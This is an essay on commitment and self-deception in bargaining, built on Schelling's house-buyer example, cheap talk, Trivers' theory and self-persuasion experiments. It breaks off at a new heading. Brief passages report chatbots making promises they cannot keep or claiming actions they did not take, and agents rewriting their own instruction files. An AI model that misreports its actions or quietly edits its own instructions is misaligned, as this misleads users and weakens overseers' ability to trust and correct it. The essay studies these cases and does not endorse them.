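# Self-Deception and Self-Modified Belief as Routes from Feigned to Genuine Commitment

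## Claiming to be bound, believing it, and being bound

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a change an agent makes in advance that leads it to carry out a threat or keep a promise it would otherwise have reason to drop. Unions that threaten strikes, states that threaten retaliation and house buyers who name a final price all rely on commitments. The party they address, the counterpart, has to judge whether the commitment is real, which is hard because anyone can say "I cannot back down." Some who say it are bluffing, some believe it but are wrong, and some will follow through.

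A bluffer who changes his own beliefs might become someone who carries out his threat. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) remarked in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man, and the biologist Robert Trivers later argued that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. Whether the change of belief is enough, and for whom, depends on distinctions that everyday talk of "credible threats" blurs.

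### Threats nobody wants to carry out

Some threats need no commitment. A shop that warns a rival it will match any price cut is only reporting what it would want to do anyway. Threats are more difficult when carrying them out would hurt the threatener too, such as threats to ram a car that does not give way, call a costly strike over a few cents an hour, or answer a small encroachment with massive retaliation. The threatener has no incentive to carry out such a threat, either before or after the other party acts. He does have an incentive to bind himself to it, because if the threat works he never has to act. Schelling drew the odd-looking corollary that the more certain a threatener is to carry out the threat if defied, the less likely he is to have to do so.

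A commitment is tested when the counterpart has refused and the threatener must carry out the threat or drop it. By then the threat can no longer deter the refusal. Only the commitment, if there is one, gives the threatener a reason to go ahead, and both sides would gain from undoing it. A counterpart who can foresee the threatener escaping the commitment at that point has good reason to refuse in the first place.

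A commitment is genuine if the agent would carry it out when tested, whatever it says or believes beforehand. An agent feigns commitment when it claims to be bound but knows it is still free to back down.

### The house and the $5,000 bet

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who tells the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. To complete the example, suppose the seller would accept $16,000 or more. Any price from $16,000 to $20,000 then leaves both at least as well off as no sale, and they are haggling over how to split the $4,000 difference.

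If the seller asks for $18,000, the buyer comes out $2,000 ahead by paying and gets nothing by walking away. He would rather pay, and a seller who knows what the house is worth to the buyer knows that too. So when the buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, he is threatening to turn down a deal he would want.

Schelling observed that it is easier to persuade someone of a truth than of a falsehood, so the buyer's best course is to make his claim true. Some ways of doing this gain him nothing. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, and the house really would be worth only $16,000 to him, but he would be no better off than if he had paid the higher price. He does better to make an irrevocable, enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house, and to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more.

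| Outcome | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| No sale | $0 | $0 |
| Sale at $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Sale at $17,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |
| Sale at $18,000 | $2,000 | −$3,000 |

With the bet in place, every price above $16,000 is worse for the buyer than walking away. He only has to show the seller the paper, and the seller must then choose between accepting $16,000 and keeping the house.

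The forfeit binds the buyer only if it is large enough. If he would lose F by paying a price p above $16,000, he is left with $20,000 − p − F, so he will still pay anything below $20,000 − F. With a forfeit of $1,000, he would pay almost $19,000, and the seller could work that out. To rule out every price above $16,000, F must be at least $4,000, so Schelling's $5,000 is more than enough.

The bet must also be "irrevocable", because otherwise the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses, in which case the third party collects nothing. The bet would then only shift the bargaining to the seller and the third party. Schelling's suggested remedy was to bet with so many people that rounding them all up would cost too much.

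Other arrangements can bind the buyer as the bet does. He may be an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Or paying more might damage his reputation intolerably, where the seller understands this and the price would become known. In that last case, a loud declaration can itself be the commitment, because speech binds when something the speaker values depends on it.

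### Why a costless claim gets discounted

Without the bet, the board or the reputation, the buyer has only cheap talk, which consists of statements that people can make without giving anything up and that bind no one. In their economics survey *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) add that the listener cannot verify such statements, though they may still affect what he believes.

Cheap talk can sometimes be informative. In one of their examples, a firm has a demanding job and an easy one to fill, and an applicant, Sally, knows her own ability while the firm does not. If Sally would be bored in the easy job if her ability were high and miserable in the demanding one if it were low, she has no reason to lie. She tells the firm her ability, and the firm believes her. But if the demanding job pays better and the firm can hardly monitor performance, Sally wants that job whatever her ability.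 She will claim high ability either way, so the firm learns nothing from the claim.

Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. The buyer's claim fails this test in the same way as Sally's. A buyer with a real limit of $16,000 would announce it, but so would a buyer willing to pay $20,000, because he would save up to $4,000 if the seller believed him. Suppose the seller initially thought that one buyer in ten has a hard limit. If all ten would make the same claim, the chance that this one is telling the truth is still one in ten.

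Their other test is whether a message is self-committing, meaning that a speaker who expects the listener to believe it has an incentive to do as he said. "I'm off to Eatery 2," said to a friend who wants to have dinner together, passes because the speaker wants to go there if the friend is going. The buyer's claim passes only trivially, because a seller who believes it drops to $16,000 and the buyer never has to turn down a higher price. The buyer needs an incentive to refuse only if the seller holds out for $18,000, and in that case he does better to pay.

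A counterpart who reasons purely from incentives ought to respond this way. Real people, as Farrell and Rabin concede, seem to lie less and question one another less than game theory implies they should. A plain assertion may well move an actual seller a little, but it gives him no good reason to move, and an experienced seller will have heard such claims before.

### Three questions inside "credible"

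Calling the buyer's claim credible can mean more than one thing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, says that an actor makes a commitment when it binds itself so that reneging would be impossible or would leave it significantly worse off. The commitment is credible when other actors believe that the actor will follow through. These definitions leave out a third, separate question, which is whether the speaker believes its own claim. Self-deception changes that belief.

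A claim is sincere if the speaker believes it, whether or not it is true. It is binding if the speaker would carry it out when tested. Observability is the chance that the counterpart correctly perceives what the speaker believes, wants or is bound to do. A seller who falls for a bluff doesn't meet this definition, because his belief about the buyer is false.

A person can claim to be bound, believe it, or be bound without the other two being true. Suppose a man decides to save for retirement, tells his wife that the money is untouchable, and means it, but keeps the money in an ordinary account. He may still spend it all on a car next spring. Fessler and Quintelier point out in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos* that the decision alone creates no tangible cost if he later changes his mind, whereas putting the savings into an account with heavy penalties for early withdrawal does.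 His wife, who has heard other resolutions, cannot tell whether he means this one.

Fessler and Quintelier distinguish subjective commitment, in which a person values a course of action for its own sake, from objective commitment, in which the person has taken a step that brings outside penalties for changing course. Either can bind a person on its own if it is strong. A man bent on revenge may need no penalty to make him follow through, though he may also falter at the critical moment. The saver's case shows only that believing "I will not touch this money" does not guarantee that he won't touch it.

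A party can be bound without claiming or believing that it is, as a slight change to Schelling's account of wage negotiations shows. In his account, union officials who want $2, and expect management to counter with $1.60, stir up the members until the officials could not accept less even if they wished to. Schelling noted that it is seldom entirely clear to either party how strong such a commitment is. Suppose the chief negotiator thinks the rallies were only for show and that he can still sign at $1.60, and management thinks so too. Both are wrong, because the members would now reject any such deal and the union is bound to strike.

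Observability can hold even when the person observed is not bound. Schelling imagined a population in which some people belong to a cult that treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, and everyone knows who belongs. A seller from outside the cult who says "$19,000" has not bound himself and does not believe that he has. The buyer knows the seller is not a member, so he can tell that the seller is only bargaining.

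In practice the three occur in different combinations, and the combination matters. Fileva (2012), in *T. Shelling. Strategies of Commitment and Other Essays*, a review of a later book of Schelling's, describes Fred, who promises to bring home a newspaper so that Jane, who is unwell, need not go out. Jane thinks him absent-minded and goes out anyway. Fred keeps his promise, but it does no good, because its purpose was to change what Jane expected. Fileva reads Schelling as making that purpose part of what commitment is, so that an attempt which fails to influence anyone has failed as a commitment. She objects with the case of Pete, who vows to be true to Laura, loses her because she does not believe him, and stays true until he dies. Surely, she argues, he succeeded in committing himself in some important sense. Fileva's view is cleaner here, because it separates whether Pete was bound from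 whether Laura could tell. Unlike Pete, though, a bargainer has little use for being bound unless the other party can tell.

The questions are even more distinct when a machine carries out the threat. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the system was automatic and largely irrevocable, so the threat did not depend on anyone's resolve when the time came to carry it out.

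In the reverse case, a promise has no mechanism behind it. A chatbot may tell a user "I will remind you tomorrow" when it will not run again until the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 requests of this sort. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open-weight models made promises they could not keep or claimed to have done things they had not in 45.9% of replies; GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, did so in 4.4%. Whether an assistant can keep such a promise depends on its tools and settings when it makes the promise. A developer who looks at the settings can tell that nothing will happen tomorrow, but a user reading the chat window cannot. Observability therefore depends on who is looking, and it may also depend on a shared understanding of what an announcement is, which groups of AI agents do not always have.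 In the repeated games in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk.

### Changing one's own mind on purpose

In the sense that matters for bargaining, self-deception is acquiring or keeping a false belief because holding it serves one's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal description that most sides can accept, in which some motive or emotion seems to lead a person to acquire and maintain a false belief despite evidence to the contrary, and the person may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Philosophers disagree about nearly everything else, including whether people deceive themselves intentionally and whether the result is a belief at all.

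Suppose the buyer has no bet, but over a week of rehearsing his speech he comes to believe that he would walk away at a dollar over $16,000. His claim, once feigned, is now sincere. His payoffs have not changed, so he would still be $2,000 better off buying at $18,000 than walking away. His new belief doesn't settle whether he would now walk away, or whether the seller can see any difference in him. If the belief itself would make him walk away, it was false when he began to talk himself into it but has become true by the time the seller refuses.

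Self-modification is an agent's deliberate change to its own instructions, memory, parameters or objective. People can do something similar slowly and indirectly, but some software can do it by editing a text file. In OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, a starting document for an AI agent's description of itself, the agent is invited to update the file as it learns who it is and asked to tell the user when it does. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) argues that a person can claim to have changed without changing, whereas an agent that loads such a file into every interaction may behave differently as soon as it edits the text. An agent that writes "I never pay more than $16,000" into its own instructions has done more than tell a seller so, but it is unclear whether it has done as much as the buyer who staked $5,000.

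## How sincere belief hides the signs of a bluff

A buyer who has talked himself into believing that he would walk away at any price above $16,000 tells the seller the same thing a bluffer would, and his words are still cheap talk. If the belief helps him, it must do so through something else, such as his voice, his face, or how quickly he answers when the seller asks why his limit is exactly $16,000. Trivers built a theory of self-deception on this possibility. Psychologists and economists have since tested parts of it, mostly by giving people a reason to persuade others and then measuring what the persuaders privately believe.

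### Trivers' argument

Trivers first proposed the idea in 1976, in his foreword to Richard Dawkins' *The Selfish Gene*. Where animals deceive one another, natural selection favours those that can detect deception. It then also favours deceivers that are harder to detect, and a deceiver that is unaware of its own deception shows fewer signs of it. Trivers concluded that evolution need not favour minds that represent the world more accurately. A false belief can spread through a population if it makes those who hold it more convincing.

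The argument depends on lies leaving visible signs, and Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* quotes Trivers on what these might be. Liars may be nervous because they have something to fear if caught, and any effort to hide their nerves can itself show, for example as a rehearsed manner. Lying is also mentally demanding, because the liar has to suppress the truth while inventing a plausible falsehood and telling it convincingly.

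Suppose the seller asks a bluffing buyer what he would do at $16,500. He would pay it, but he has to hide that, work out what a buyer with a hard limit would say, and say it without a suspicious pause. A buyer who believes in his limit only has to answer the question, and he isn't afraid of being caught because he doesn't think he is lying.

The fullest statement of the theory is von Hippel and Trivers's (2011) *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. They mainly argue that self-deception evolved because it lets people avoid showing the cues of conscious deception. It also spares them the mental effort of lying, which helps even when nobody is looking for signs of strain. They extend the theory from particular lies to people's general opinion of themselves. People who think too well of themselves show more confidence than is warranted, and confidence brings social advantages.

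A self-deceiver seems to need to know the truth in order to hide it from himself. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that the mind is divided. A person may consciously remember or feel one thing and unconsciously another, and automatic mental processes may differ from deliberate ones. If they are right, the self-deceiver still knows the truth unconsciously, and this knowledge might affect behaviour he does not control. The theory works only if unconscious knowledge is less visible in his behaviour than conscious knowledge would be.

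Most of the research concerns people's inflated views of their own abilities, but Trivers's *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* also lists false narratives of intention as a form of self-deception. The theory therefore covers a bluffer who comes to believe his own false account of what he intends.

Von Hippel and Trivers also argue that self-deception can reduce retribution if the deception is discovered. This is plausible, since people usually forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie. A dealer who sells a car with a failing gearbox may end up in court if he knew about the fault, but may only lose a customer if he believed the gearbox was sound. To benefit, though, he has to convince others that he believed it, and a dealer who had lied would make the same claim.

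This leniency also has a drawback for someone making a threat. If people forgive him because he meant what he said at the time, backing down harms his reputation less, so a loud declaration of the kind Schelling described binds him less. A bluffer who expects no forgiveness may therefore have more reason to follow through than a sincere person who expects to be forgiven.

A commentary on the 2011 article made a further prediction based on the arms race between deceivers and detectors. If self-deception helps deceivers avoid detection, it should vary with the risk of detection, which depends on factors such as the status of the person deceived and the number of people listening. By the same reasoning, the buyer has less need to convince himself before emailing the seller than before meeting her and her lawyer in person.

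### How well people catch liars

Trivers' argument is weaker if people are bad at spotting lies, because a conscious bluffer then has little to fear. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, pooled research from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths in real time, with no special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so they leaned towards believing what they heard. Professional experience does not seem to help, since police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists do no better than students.

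These figures suggest that a seller would learn little from watching a buyer's face. Suppose again that one buyer in ten who names a limit of $16,000 really has that limit, and that the seller judges honesty as well as the average person in these studies. Out of 100 buyers, she will believe about 6 of the 10 who are telling the truth and about 48 of the 90 who are bluffing. The chance that a buyer really has that limit therefore rises only from 10% to about 11% when he seems honest to her.

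The buyer therefore gains little by believing his own claim. He would pass for honest 53% of the time as a conscious bluffer, and 61% of the time if sincere belief made him as convincing as someone telling the truth.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested whether people detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few reliable signs to find. Research on the signs themselves points to the second explanation. Psychologists have examined 158 possible behavioural cues to deception and found that most have nothing to do with lying, while the rest are generally only weakly related to it. This is a bigger problem for Trivers than inattention would be. Opponents could learn to notice signs they had been missing, but if lies barely show, sharper opponents gain little and a sincere belief has little to conceal.

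Liars in laboratory studies generally know that they are lying, often because the experimenter asked them to, and they still go undetected about half the time. Defenders of the theory therefore cannot argue that lies are hard to spot because liars have already deceived themselves.

Their better reply is that the laboratory makes lying too easy. The listener is usually a stranger who has little at stake and cannot ask follow-up questions. Trivers points out that people who meet anonymously or rarely don't know how the speaker normally behaves, so they have to rely on general signs of lying. A wife, by contrast, may notice that her husband is talking faster than usual. Outside the laboratory, people also try to deceive recruiters and loan officers, who lose money if they are fooled and can take their time.

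The theory might hold even if people are poor at detecting lies in every setting. Bond and DePaulo note that people's ability to tell lies from truths is still a larger effect than roughly 60% of those social psychologists have meta-analyzed. A small edge that recurs over many encounters and generations could have shaped how people think. That would help explain why people deceive themselves, but it would not show that self-deception will help a particular buyer on a given occasion.

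Hartwig and Bond also found that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence, with a correlation of 0.59. A listener may therefore disbelieve a speaker who fumbles, whether or not fumbling has anything to do with lying. Believing his own claim might help the buyer in another way, by making him fluent and assured so that he does not look like the listener's idea of a liar.

The objection mostly holds for strangers who make a single deal. The buyer and seller of a house may meet only twice, and a plain bluff would probably go undetected about half the time. The objection is weaker for a union leader and a manager who have bargained every spring for ten years and know how the other looks under pressure.

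### What the need to persuade does to belief

People seem to come to believe what they need others to believe. The clearest evidence comes from *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions between 2019 and 2021. The organisers randomly chose who would argue for and against each motion, so a difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and filled in a survey just before speaking.

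One debate motion regretted the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. The survey asked debaters how likely it was that more than 35% of Britons interviewed for a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks. If true, this would help the side arguing for the motion. Accurate answers improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize, so both sides had a reason to report what they really thought.

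After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides differed by 7 percentage points in their estimates of the probability that facts favouring the motion were true, and by 6 points in their estimates of the chance that the proposing side would win most of the parallel debates. The second estimate excluded the debater's own debate, so it measured confidence in the case rather than in the debater's own skill. Schwardmann and colleagues also asked debaters to divide money between charities, one of which suited one side of the motion. Before the debate, they found no reliable difference in how the two sides divided it.

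The gaps remained after debaters spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments. Debaters had been listening, since in the online tournaments they could think of 3.5 arguments for the other side afterwards, up from 2.8 before. The gap in factual beliefs was still 5 points, and about 80% as large the next day. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 also made no clear difference, though at the higher stake self-persuasion cost debaters about €2 each in expected winnings. Experienced debaters had a smaller gap in factual beliefs than novices, but they were just as overconfident about their side's chances.

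All these people knew that their side had been assigned at random. The buyer who rehearses a limit has a stake in it that lasts longer than an afternoon, so he might persuade himself more thoroughly than they did. But he also has direct access to how much he wants the house, which should make persuading himself harder.

Two of the three researchers had earlier run a laboratory experiment in Munich that is closer to Trivers' theory, because participants had to persuade others about themselves. In groups of four, 288 people took an intelligence test of 15 visual puzzles. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing someone, face to face, that they had done well. Before any of these meetings, everyone privately estimated their chance of being among the top two in their group, again with money depending on accuracy. Accurate estimates would average 50%, but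 participants who expected to persuade someone gave an average of 62.0%, and the others gave 57.8%.

That result only just reached statistical significance, and it was no longer significant when one participant in the comparison group, who had answered 5%, was excluded. A follow-up with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%. The estimated effect across both experiments was about 6 percentage points, or 0.31 of a standard deviation.

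*Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019) used a different method to separate belief from bluff. Online workers took a general-knowledge test. Half of them then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had scored well, and only afterwards learned that they could also earn money by estimating their score accurately. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order. Anyone who was bluffing in the essay should have dropped the pretence once accuracy paid, but those who wrote the essay first gave higher estimates than those who wrote it second. Schwardmann and colleagues put the difference at a small 0.65 of a question on a scale that ran to 31, or 0.11 of a standard deviation.

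Participants in these experiments seem to have arrived at their beliefs by being selective about evidence, not by deciding to believe. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, had participants watch videos of a man called Mark before writing a persuasive message about him. If Mark behaved badly in the first few videos, participants assigned to praise him kept watching until they saw him do something good. They also came to think better of him and to expect that other people would too. In the experiment by Soldà and colleagues, some participants could choose ten of their test answers to check, and those who had to be persuasive tended to choose in ways that brought good news. The debaters put more work into arguments for their own side and then apparently failed to allow for this. A buyer could do the same by spending the week reading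 about damp and subsidence and never walking past the house.

Such one-sided preparation might mislead people even if misleading them served no purpose, so the experiments do not show that self-deception exists in order to deceive others. An older result fits Trivers' theory poorly. In 1959 Festinger and Carlsmith paid students to tell someone else that a dull task was enjoyable. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that students paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher than an unpaid group did, on a scale from −5 to 5, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. If people deceived themselves in order to persuade, the larger payment should not have produced less belief. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, whereas students who had lied for $1 felt a need to justify it. The Munich follow-up tested for other motives, including guilt about lying and a wish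 to appear consistent, and found no evidence for them, but it found some tentative support for a desire to persuade.

The laboratory studies may also overstate the effect. The average effect in the debating competitions was 21% of the average in the seven laboratory studies for which Schwardmann and colleagues could make the comparison. They suggest that journals may favour striking results and that experimenters may choose topics on which people are easily swayed. They knew of an exact replication of only one of those studies, a mock lawsuit from 1995, and the effect in the replication was about half the original.

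### Whether the belief persuades anyone

Evidence that people deceive themselves is not enough to show that doing so makes them more persuasive. In the experiment with Mark, people who watched the videos selectively and came to believe their own message also wrote the most persuasive messages. Von Hippel told Scientific American's *Living a Lie* that this one study showed all the steps Trivers had outlined. Similarly, debaters whose beliefs matched the side they drew got higher scores from the adjudicators. Something else might explain the success in both cases. For example, a debater who already agrees with a motion has probably heard more good arguments for it.

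The Munich experiment dealt with this problem by raising and lowering people's confidence at random. After the test, a computer drew a coloured ball for each person who would try to persuade others. The ball had a 75% chance of being black if the person had placed in the top two of their group, and a 25% chance otherwise. A black ball was therefore a sign of a good result, but it was sometimes wrong, and two people who had done equally well could come away with different beliefs by luck.

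Each then sat opposite an interviewer and stated in one sentence the chance that he or she had finished in the top two. The interviewer had a few seconds to study the speaker's face and later earned more for judging correctly. For every percentage point that the ball added to a speaker's private confidence, the interviewer's estimate rose by 0.32 points. Confident people might claim higher chances, so the researchers also compared speakers who had claimed the same number, and the effect was still 0.29 points.

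So the interviewers responded to something other than the words, as Trivers' theory requires. But they may have been responding to mood rather than to belief itself, since someone who has just had good news is likely to be in a better mood.

The benefit is small in any case. Expecting to persuade someone raised people's confidence by about 6 points, and each point of confidence raised the interviewer's estimate by about a third of a point, so self-deception would have raised that estimate by about 2 points out of 100. That could change the result of a close contest for €15, but it probably wouldn't move a seller from $18,000 to $16,000.

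The theory implies that self-deception should help most against an alert listener. The Munich researchers also tried to test this, by giving some interviewers a three-minute tutorial on spotting lies. With these interviewers, private confidence seemed to bring no advantage, while having actually done well did. But by chance, almost everyone in this part of the experiment drew a ball that matched their real performance, so the researchers could hardly tell the effect of confidence from the effect of ability, and the question remains unsettled.

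Research outside the laboratory is suggestive at best. Murphy and colleagues followed 894 high-school boys over two school years and found that those who overrated their sporting ability became more popular. Scientific American reported that overrating their intelligence did not have the same effect, possibly because these boys cared more about sport.

A listener can also allow for self-deception without being able to see it. Before the online debates, Schwardmann and colleagues asked the adjudicators to predict how far apart the two sides' beliefs would be. The adjudicators predicted a gap of 10.5 points on the facts, compared with an actual gap of 7.8, and were almost exactly right about the gap in confidence. They could do this without reading anyone's face because they knew how arguing a case affects people's beliefs. Likewise, a seller who has dealt with many buyers may accept that a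 buyer is sincere and still discount what he says.

### From confidence to threats

Nearly all this evidence concerns beliefs about facts, such as how someone did on a test or whether a statistic is true. Schwardmann and colleagues compare nine experiments, including their own. In some, participants bargained over a wage or a legal settlement and came to see the outcome that suited them as the fair one, a belief that can cause negotiations to break down. None of the nine measured whether someone who threatened to refuse an offer believed the threat, or whether the other side did.

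An experiment by Charness and colleagues, described by Soldà and colleagues, comes closer. Participants could discourage an opponent from entering a contest by overstating their own strength. They overstated it more when doing so was the best way to keep the opponent out, and there were signs that they were not fully aware of exaggerating. "I am strong" can deter a rival as a threat does, but it is a claim about ability. If the rival enters anyway, the contest will show who is stronger, whatever the speaker then decides. A buyer who says that he will walk away must still decide whether to do so once the seller refuses.

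This difference affects how much a listener can learn from sincerity. In Munich, people who had scored higher were more confident on average, so visible confidence was some evidence of ability. A buyer's visible belief in his limit helps a seller predict what the buyer will do only if buyers who believe they would walk away are more likely to do so.

Suppose ten buyers each tell a seller that their limit is $16,000. One really has that limit, three have talked themselves into believing they do, and six are bluffing. If the seller could judge sincerity perfectly, she could rule out the six bluffers, but she couldn't tell the other four apart because they all believe what they say. If the three self-deceivers would give in when she held out for $18,000, she would have a 75% chance of getting that price from any one of the four. If their belief would make them walk away, she would have no chance.

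## How a believed threat changes what the threatener would do

A buyer may sincerely believe that he would walk away rather than pay $18,000, and still pay when the seller insists on that price. Whether he pays depends on exactly what he believes. He may think that he cannot pay more than $16,000, that he would owe a penalty if he did, that the seller is about to give in, or that he is too stubborn to budge. Any of these beliefs would make his claim sincere, but they give him different reasons to refuse, and not all of those reasons still hold after the seller rejects his offer.

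### What Schelling said about resolve

Schelling's remark about the truly obstinate man comes from a passage where he argues that intelligence, money and skill are not always advantages in bargaining. His next example is a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. Schelling thinks the man is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Bloodshot eyes suggest to the householder that he might hurt himself badly over $10, though a sane man could feign madness to give the same impression. Schelling does not say whether this man would actually stab himself.

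Schelling came closer to discussing self-deception when he distinguished two kinds of fooling. A buyer can lie about facts, such as his income. But suppose each side knows everything about the other, and the buyer says he has firmly resolved to stop at $16,000, although both know he would pay up to $20,000. If the seller gives in, Schelling asked, has the buyer fooled her, has he convinced her of the truth, or did he not know himself what he would do next? A buyer who "feels" resolved because he is convinced that she will give in may say afterwards that he was "not fooling." Schelling concluded only that talk of bluffing and fooling does not adequately describe what happened. The buyer meant what he said, but because the seller gave in, nobody found out whether he would have walked away.

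The advice to make the claim true concerns the buyer's incentives, and a real $5,000 bet works even if the buyer feels no resolve. But in Schelling's story of the cult, belief alone can be enough. He wrote that "cross my heart" is, "or is believed to be," absolutely binding for its members, so the oath can work even if nothing happens to those who break it. A member who swears to a limit then really has that limit, because he expects to suffer if he goes past it.

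Schelling also saw that a mistaken belief could commit a threatener to his threat. A threatener might pretend to believe that carrying out the threat would do him little harm, so that others expect him to act on that mistake. The pretence makes sense only if someone who really held the belief would carry out the threat. A threatener might also pretend to want revenge whatever the harm to himself, but Schelling suspected that this works best for people who truly are vengeful.

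These remarks leave open where the power to commit comes from. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, point out that Schelling assumed either that people have this power or that others are credulous. Trivers's theory helps explain the credulity, because a sincere threatener might look convincing, but it does not explain why he would carry out the threat.

### What a refusal does to each belief

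Suppose the buyer has misread a letter from his bank and thinks it will not lend him enough to pay more than $16,000. The seller's refusal gives him no reason to doubt this. He does not weigh paying $18,000 against going home, because he thinks he cannot pay that much. He leaves just as he would if the bank really had set that limit, and since he never asks for a larger loan, he never discovers his mistake.

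In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The strategist Herman Kahn proposed winning by conspicuously throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Fessler and Quintelier note that the car might have a second, hidden means of steering, which would make the gesture a trick on the other driver. But if the driver who threw out the wheel doesn't know about it either, he will drive straight on because he falsely believes he cannot swerve, unless someone shows him the hidden steering in time.

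A buyer who believes in a penalty knows he could pay, but he thinks he would lose more than he gained by paying. He can't learn from the seller's refusal whether the penalty exists. He could find out only by paying, and his belief keeps him from doing that. A member of the cult who always keeps his oaths never learns what happens to people who break theirs, unless he sees somebody else break one and prosper. His belief may also be partly right for the wrong reason. No curse would fall on him if he broke an oath, but neighbours who believe in the curse may refuse to deal with an oath-breaker.

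A buyer may believe "I am the kind of man who walks away." The seller's refusal does not contradict this belief, but the belief gives him no reason to leave, because he is still $2,000 better off buying at $18,000. The belief is a forecast of his own choice, and he can make it false by paying. It will make him leave only if he would hate to be wrong about himself or treats the question as settled. Fessler and Quintelier point out that people fall out of love and lose faith in causes, and the buyer may likewise be wrong about what he will want when the seller refuses.

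Sometimes holding a belief of this kind could help make it true. Fileva discusses Schelling's example of a man defusing a bomb, who is in danger only if his hands tremble. If he were confident that he was safe, his hands would not tremble and he would be safe. Schelling asked whether the man could rationally persuade himself of this. A buyer whose confidence keeps him from dithering might be in a similar position, though whether people can choose what to believe is a separate problem.

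Confidence in one's own resolve can also leave a person less bound. Fessler and Quintelier describe an alcoholic who is demoted for drinking and resolves to quit. He expects his shame to fade, so he posts a copy of the demotion letter on his liquor cabinet. A man certain of his willpower would see no need for the letter. Likewise, a buyer sure of his own firmness has little reason to look for someone to take a $5,000 bet.

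The seller's refusal refutes only one of the four beliefs, the belief that she will give in. Until she refuses, that belief may help the buyer. In Schelling's account of pure bargaining, each side concedes only because it expects the other not to. If the seller sees that the buyer is certain of winning, she may conclude that he will not concede, and so give in herself. But the buyer who "feels" resolved bases his resolve only on the forecast that she will give in. When she insists on $18,000, he loses his original reason for holding firm and has to decide again.

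### A bet that does not exist

The house example shows how much a false belief in a penalty could be worth. Suppose the buyer asked his lawyer to arrange the $5,000 bet, and the lawyer never did. The buyer is not sure. Let q be his credence in the bet, meaning the probability he assigns to its being in force. If he pays a price p above $16,000, he gains $20,000 − p on the house and expects to lose $5,000 × q on the bet. If he cares only about his average gain in money, he refuses whenever

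20,000 − p < 5,000q.

He therefore refuses $19,000 if q is more than 0.2, and $17,000 if q is more than 0.6. If q is at least 0.8, he refuses every price above $16,000.

| Buyer's credence in the bet | Expected forfeit | Highest price he would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| 0.2 | $1,000 | $19,000 |
| 0.5 | $2,500 | $17,500 |
| 0.6 | $3,000 | $17,000 |
| 0.8 | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| 1 | $5,000 | $16,000 |

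Partial belief thus gives partial commitment. A buyer who thinks there is an even chance that the bet exists behaves like one who has really staked $2,500, and a seller who knew this could hold out for $17,500. The buyer doesn't need complete certainty, however, because he refuses the same prices at any credence from 0.8 to 1. A larger imaginary bet can also make up for doubt, since one of $10,000 at a credence of 0.4 works as well as a certain forfeit of $4,000.

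The seller gains by correcting the buyer's false belief. If his credence in the bet is 0.5, proof that there is no bet raises the most he would pay from $17,500 to $20,000. Schelling observed that one can sometimes undo an opponent's commitment by showing him that he is not committed or has miscalculated, and that this leaves the opponent worse off. A commitment that the seller can undo this way breaks Schelling's rule that a threatener's adversary must not have the power to release him. Schelling wrote that such a commitment is in effect to a third party, "real or fictitious." The seller cannot bribe a fictitious third party to cancel the bet, as she might a real one, but she can show that he does not exist, which may be cheaper.

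Her word alone should not persuade the buyer. She would tell him the bet was void whether or not it was, so her statement is cheap talk, as his own claim was. She needs something he can check, such as a statement from his lawyer. Schelling's point that truths are easier to prove than falsehoods was the buyer's reason for making a real bet, but it now favours the seller.

The buyer may check for himself whether the bet is binding. Before the seller answers, he is better off not asking his lawyer, since doubt about the bet would weaken his position. Once she has insisted on $18,000, he has a reason to ask. With a credence of 0.5 that the bet is binding, he would refuse that price, because the expected forfeit of $2,500 is more than the $2,000 he would gain. But there is an even chance that the lawyer would tell him he is free to pay, which would leave him $2,000 better off, so the call is worth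 $1,000 to him on average. Even at a credence of 0.95 it is worth $100. Only a buyer who is completely certain sees nothing to gain from calling, and a seller who expects the others to call has good reason to refuse them.

### Anger after a failed forecast

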